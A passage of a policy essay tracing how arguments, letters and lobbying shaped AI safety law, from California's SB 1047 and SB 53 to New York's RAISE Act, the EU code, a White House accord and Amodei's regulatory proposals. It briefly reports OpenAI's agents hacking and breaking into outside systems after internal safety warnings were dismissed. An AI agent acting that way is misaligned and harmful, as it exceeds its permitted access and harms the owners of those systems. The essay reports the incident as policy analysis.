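- Each developer had to publish a safety protocol, with limited redactions, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.
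- From 2026, each had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted report and give the attorney general the full one on request.
- No developer could prevent or punish an employee's report to the state about a breach or a dangerous model.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This would have given legal force to the race to the top, because a company that improved its protocol would have made its rivals' look worse in court. But if all the companies had weakened their protocols together, each would still have looked normal. The bill partly guarded against this by making the comparison relevant but not conclusive. An American appeals court took a similar view in 1932, when it held a tug owner liable for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried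 them.

The fines were modest for companies of this size. A violation could be fined only if it caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first fine could reach $100 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every day in the first half of 2026. If skipping a precaution had a one-in-five chance of leading to such a fine, the expected cost would be $20 million, and a company that considered nothing else would skip any precaution more expensive than that. Damages could add much more, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before anyone came to harm.

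### The letters that changed the bill

The influence of argument is clearest in the changes between the March 2024 version of the bill and the final one. In its April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a letter from the Future of Life Institute. The institute supported the bill but warned that "ulterior motives" could compromise a company's assessment of its own protocol, and that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The March version called for outside audits only "as appropriate". The institute asked for compulsory audits, the committee suggested that Wiener consider them, and the final bill required them every year.

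The institute's letter preceded the change, proposed a specific measure and gave an incentive argument for it. The letter may not have been decisive, since independent audits are a common idea and others may have asked for the same thing. But the letter is much better evidence of influence than a general resemblance between a campaign and a law.

Opponents also changed the bill's text. The March version required a developer to determine before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. A coalition of industry associations called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, since a developer that couldn't rule out the danger could still train the model with safeguards. The final version still dropped the requirement. The coalition also objected to a duty to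 follow all industry best practices, which nobody had defined. The final version only required developers to consider them.

In July 2024, Anthropic made its own incentive argument in a letter to legislators. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of prescribing precautions in advance, and suggested that courts weigh the quality of a company's safety protocol. In August, Wiener removed a proposed regulator from the bill, limited the fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. His office publicly said that the amendments responded to Anthropic's concerns, which makes this the best-documented case of a company's argument changing the bill. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

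OpenAI opposed the bill even after these amendments. In an August letter, Jason Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with national security risks. His predictions about innovation and engineers are also an incentive argument, but they concern how companies and engineers would respond to the law rather than what they would do without it.

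AI companies' earlier statements and promises became evidence for regulating them. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the bill's dangers as "imagined threats". The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered by quoting the 2023 statement on extinction that company heads had signed. Their signatures had made the danger harder for the industry's lobbyists to deny. The committee also cited the White House commitments of that year, noting that the companies the bill would regulate had promised similar safeguards. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify such commitments, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

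### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted the moral case for acting, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

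Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, replied with a moral accusation. In a California State Senate press release, he called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

Governors have incentives too. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Silicon Valley's opposition is another possible reason for the veto, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggests. Newsom's next decision on frontier AI offers a test of the reason he gave, because if the size threshold had been decisive, he should have insisted on a different one.

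Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies than in which companies they cover.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
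| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 dropped the most expensive requirements of SB 1047, as would be expected if industry pressure shaped the law. But Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and the expert group he appointed after the veto recommended starting with transparency. Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's support in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers.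 Companies would first disclose their tests and incidents, and legislators could then use that evidence to write precise rules. Both explanations fit the change between the bills, and it is impossible to tell from their texts which mattered more.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 with an argument about incentives that is missing from the findings of SB 1047. The company argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal requirement would let them compete on equal terms. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. Lobbying records are of limited help because California requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not their position on each bill or the arguments they use.

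SB 53 changes a company's incentives, because a developer that breaks its own published plan now breaks the law. But the largest fine is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes at its rate in the first half of 2026. The law also gives a company a reason to promise less, because each company writes its own plan. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law may not have been the cause, since the company's staff had been discussing a change since January 2025, long before the bill passed.

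### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path in a single year. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones. The final law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It closely resembles California's compromise, SB 53, which served as its template.

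The European Union started with a binding law, the AI Act, and worked with companies and outside experts on a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code depends on goodwill for signatures, but a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, which allows fines large enough to matter even to a very large company. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in turnover, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

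### The White House Accord

The American federal government has relied much more on goodwill. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It begins from the norm that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Donald Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

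The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists those that the companies accepted in December:

| Deadline | What each company promised | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether managers must listen to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | When the auditor must finish |
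| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How fast the work goes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What happens if they prove too weak |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold an independent board committee's review of compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

No law penalises a company that misses these dates, but a company might still comply to avoid angering the administration. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House had shown in June that it could force Anthropic's models offline. Six rivals also agreed to the same dates, which reduces the fear that one of them will pay for controls while the others don't. They may still worry about companies that haven't signed, including those in China.

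An internal team is the weakest of these measures unless it has the power to stop a release. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI needed managers who would act on the warnings its staff had already given.

How much outside auditors help depends a lot on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked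 some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the ordinary plants did in Gujarat. SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, but it would also have required auditors to follow state regulations and developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Auditors who deliberately misrepresented their findings would have faced fines. The accord's signatories could voluntarily publish their audit reports or let a third party choose the auditors.

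### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill's central claim is the norm that nobody should build such a system, however careful they are.

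An enforced federal ban would also change the companies' payoffs. Anthropic could stop without handing the lead to OpenAI, since OpenAI would have to stop too. The ban would not bind a company in China, so supporters who accept the race diagnosis also need a treaty or another way to restrain foreign developers. Within the United States, much would depend on which precursor traits the ban listed. Reason objects that the list would cover AI systems already in use. A narrower list would be easier to defend but would give companies more room to build dangerous systems that have none of the listed traits.

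The bill has not become law, so it has no legal effect on anyone's payoffs. The threat of a ban could still lead companies to accept milder rules, though there is no direct evidence that the accord's signatories did so for this reason. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That brought him closer to Amodei, who rejects a general pause but also wants the law to restrict AI that builds better AI.

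### Amodei's proposed rules

In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Outside experts would test each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block its release. He warned against going further before the dangers required it. By November, he also wanted the government to be able to stop companies from training a model or using it internally.

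His November outline has five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development. Lifland quotes the details of most of them. The table shows how each would affect a company if Congress backed it with penalties.

| Proposed rule | Effect on a company's payoffs | What would still rely on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
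| Assess the risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Concealing a known danger becomes expensive | Candour in the company's own assessment |
| Testing by a government agency or licensed outsiders | A rushed company can't skip the tests | Full cooperation with the testers |
| Outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | A breach is more likely to come to light | Staff telling them where to look |
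| A wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Finishing a model first brings less advantage in research | Honest reporting of when the model was ready |
| Government power to block a model | A dangerous model may earn nothing | Fair decisions by officials |

The speed limit is the most original of these proposals. It would temporarily bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

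Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of OpenAI. If it alone waits 60 days before using a new model in its research, it could lose as much as two thirds of its lead. If a rule requires OpenAI to wait too, Anthropic can keep all 90 days. Such a rule removes much of the disadvantage of waiting, which a voluntary wait can't do. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which is short enough to limit how much of its lead it gives up.

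A company could get around the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland assumes that this doesn't happen and that the rule covers every improvement from January 2027. Even under these assumptions, in the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Officials would also struggle to tell from outside which model a company's researchers were using, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators, who could see this.

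Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research over rules that block a model until it is safe enough. Computing power is easier to measure, whereas such rules require officials to make disputed judgements about risk. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts it more than companies to weigh the public's interest against the companies' own.

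Amodei and Lifland disagree most strongly about China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Lifland believes domestic rules alone can't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

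Anthropic could profit from these rules. It already works with embedded evaluators and has begun to wait between models, so a law would force its rivals to bear costs that it has already accepted. A profit-seeking company in that position would want the law as much as a cautious one. Two other parts of the proposal are harder to explain as self-interest, because they could be expensive for Anthropic. Amodei says obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care, and states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz supports both, though he agrees with Amodei that liability alone can't ensure safety, because "the incentives do not line up". But proposing a law costs little compared with obeying one, so what Anthropic does when Congress starts to weaken or strengthen the text will be better evidence of what it wants.

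### What moved policy

The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024 did not inspire SB 1047's original protection for whistleblowers. The March version of the bill already prohibited companies from silencing or punishing employees who reported breaches to the attorney general. The scandal could have influenced only the later additions. By August, the bill also protected employees who reported a dangerous model when their employer had broken no law, and required each company to have an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

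Amodei notes that the White House Accord "advocated similar steps" to his proposal for embedded evaluators, which he had published earlier in September. The timing is consistent with his having influenced the accord but doesn't prove it, and the resemblance is loose. An outside auditor who visits a company is less intrusive than an evaluator who works there with an employee's access, and the Future of Life Institute had asked California for outside audits more than two years earlier. The case for Amodei's influence would be much stronger if the accord had required employee-like access, a distinctive feature of his plan.

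Incidents influenced some policymakers. Amodei cites the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, along with faster progress, as a reason for his September call to slow down. He had already described commercial pressure as a danger, so the incentive argument alone had not changed his position. Basu likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policies change when a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. On this account, the break-ins gave politicians a reason to act in 2026, and years of argument had supplied the audits and evaluators they could use. Advocates can thus influence a government's response even if they have little control over its timing.

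Elections and money affect the politics of AI regulation. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published his proposals as power was about to shift in Washington and calls for restrictions were growing. In 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in funding. That November, it said it would oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. Hochul signed the weaker version of his bill a month later. The fund may have influenced her, but she also had SB 53 as a ready-made compromise, and nothing on the public record shows which explanation is right. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

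Many advocates of AI regulation appeal to rivalry with China, but so do its opponents. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that winning the AI race requires clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles", according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. A politician who mentions the race therefore hasn't necessarily been persuaded by safety advocates' incentive argument. A better sign of the argument's success would be a finding that competition leads companies to neglect safety, together with a measure that binds all of them.

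*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in public remarks on the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials who share that preference can accept every warning about competition and still choose voluntary promises over regulation.

To measure how much an argument matters, a researcher would ideally compare similar legislatures that faced the same incidents and lobbying but differed in whether they heard the argument. The closest case is California, where the same governor considered bills from the same sponsor in 2024 and 2025. But the second bill had weaker requirements, and Anthropic endorsed it after giving the first only qualified approval. Between the two bills, an expert group also published a report, and a new president cancelled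 the previous administration's order on AI. Any of these changes could explain why Newsom signed the second bill.

Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The three laws provide less evidence about what persuades legislators than three independent decisions would. New York revised its bill to resemble California's, so those two laws are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

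Much of the persuasion also happens without a public record. A governor's staff may meet a company's lobbyists, a safety group and a campaign donor in the same week, and the veto message or signing statement will contain only the reasons the governor is willing to defend. Newsom's calendar and correspondence could show whom he heard before he rejected SB 1047 and what they told him, but might not show whether he would have signed it if nobody had mentioned companies leaving California.
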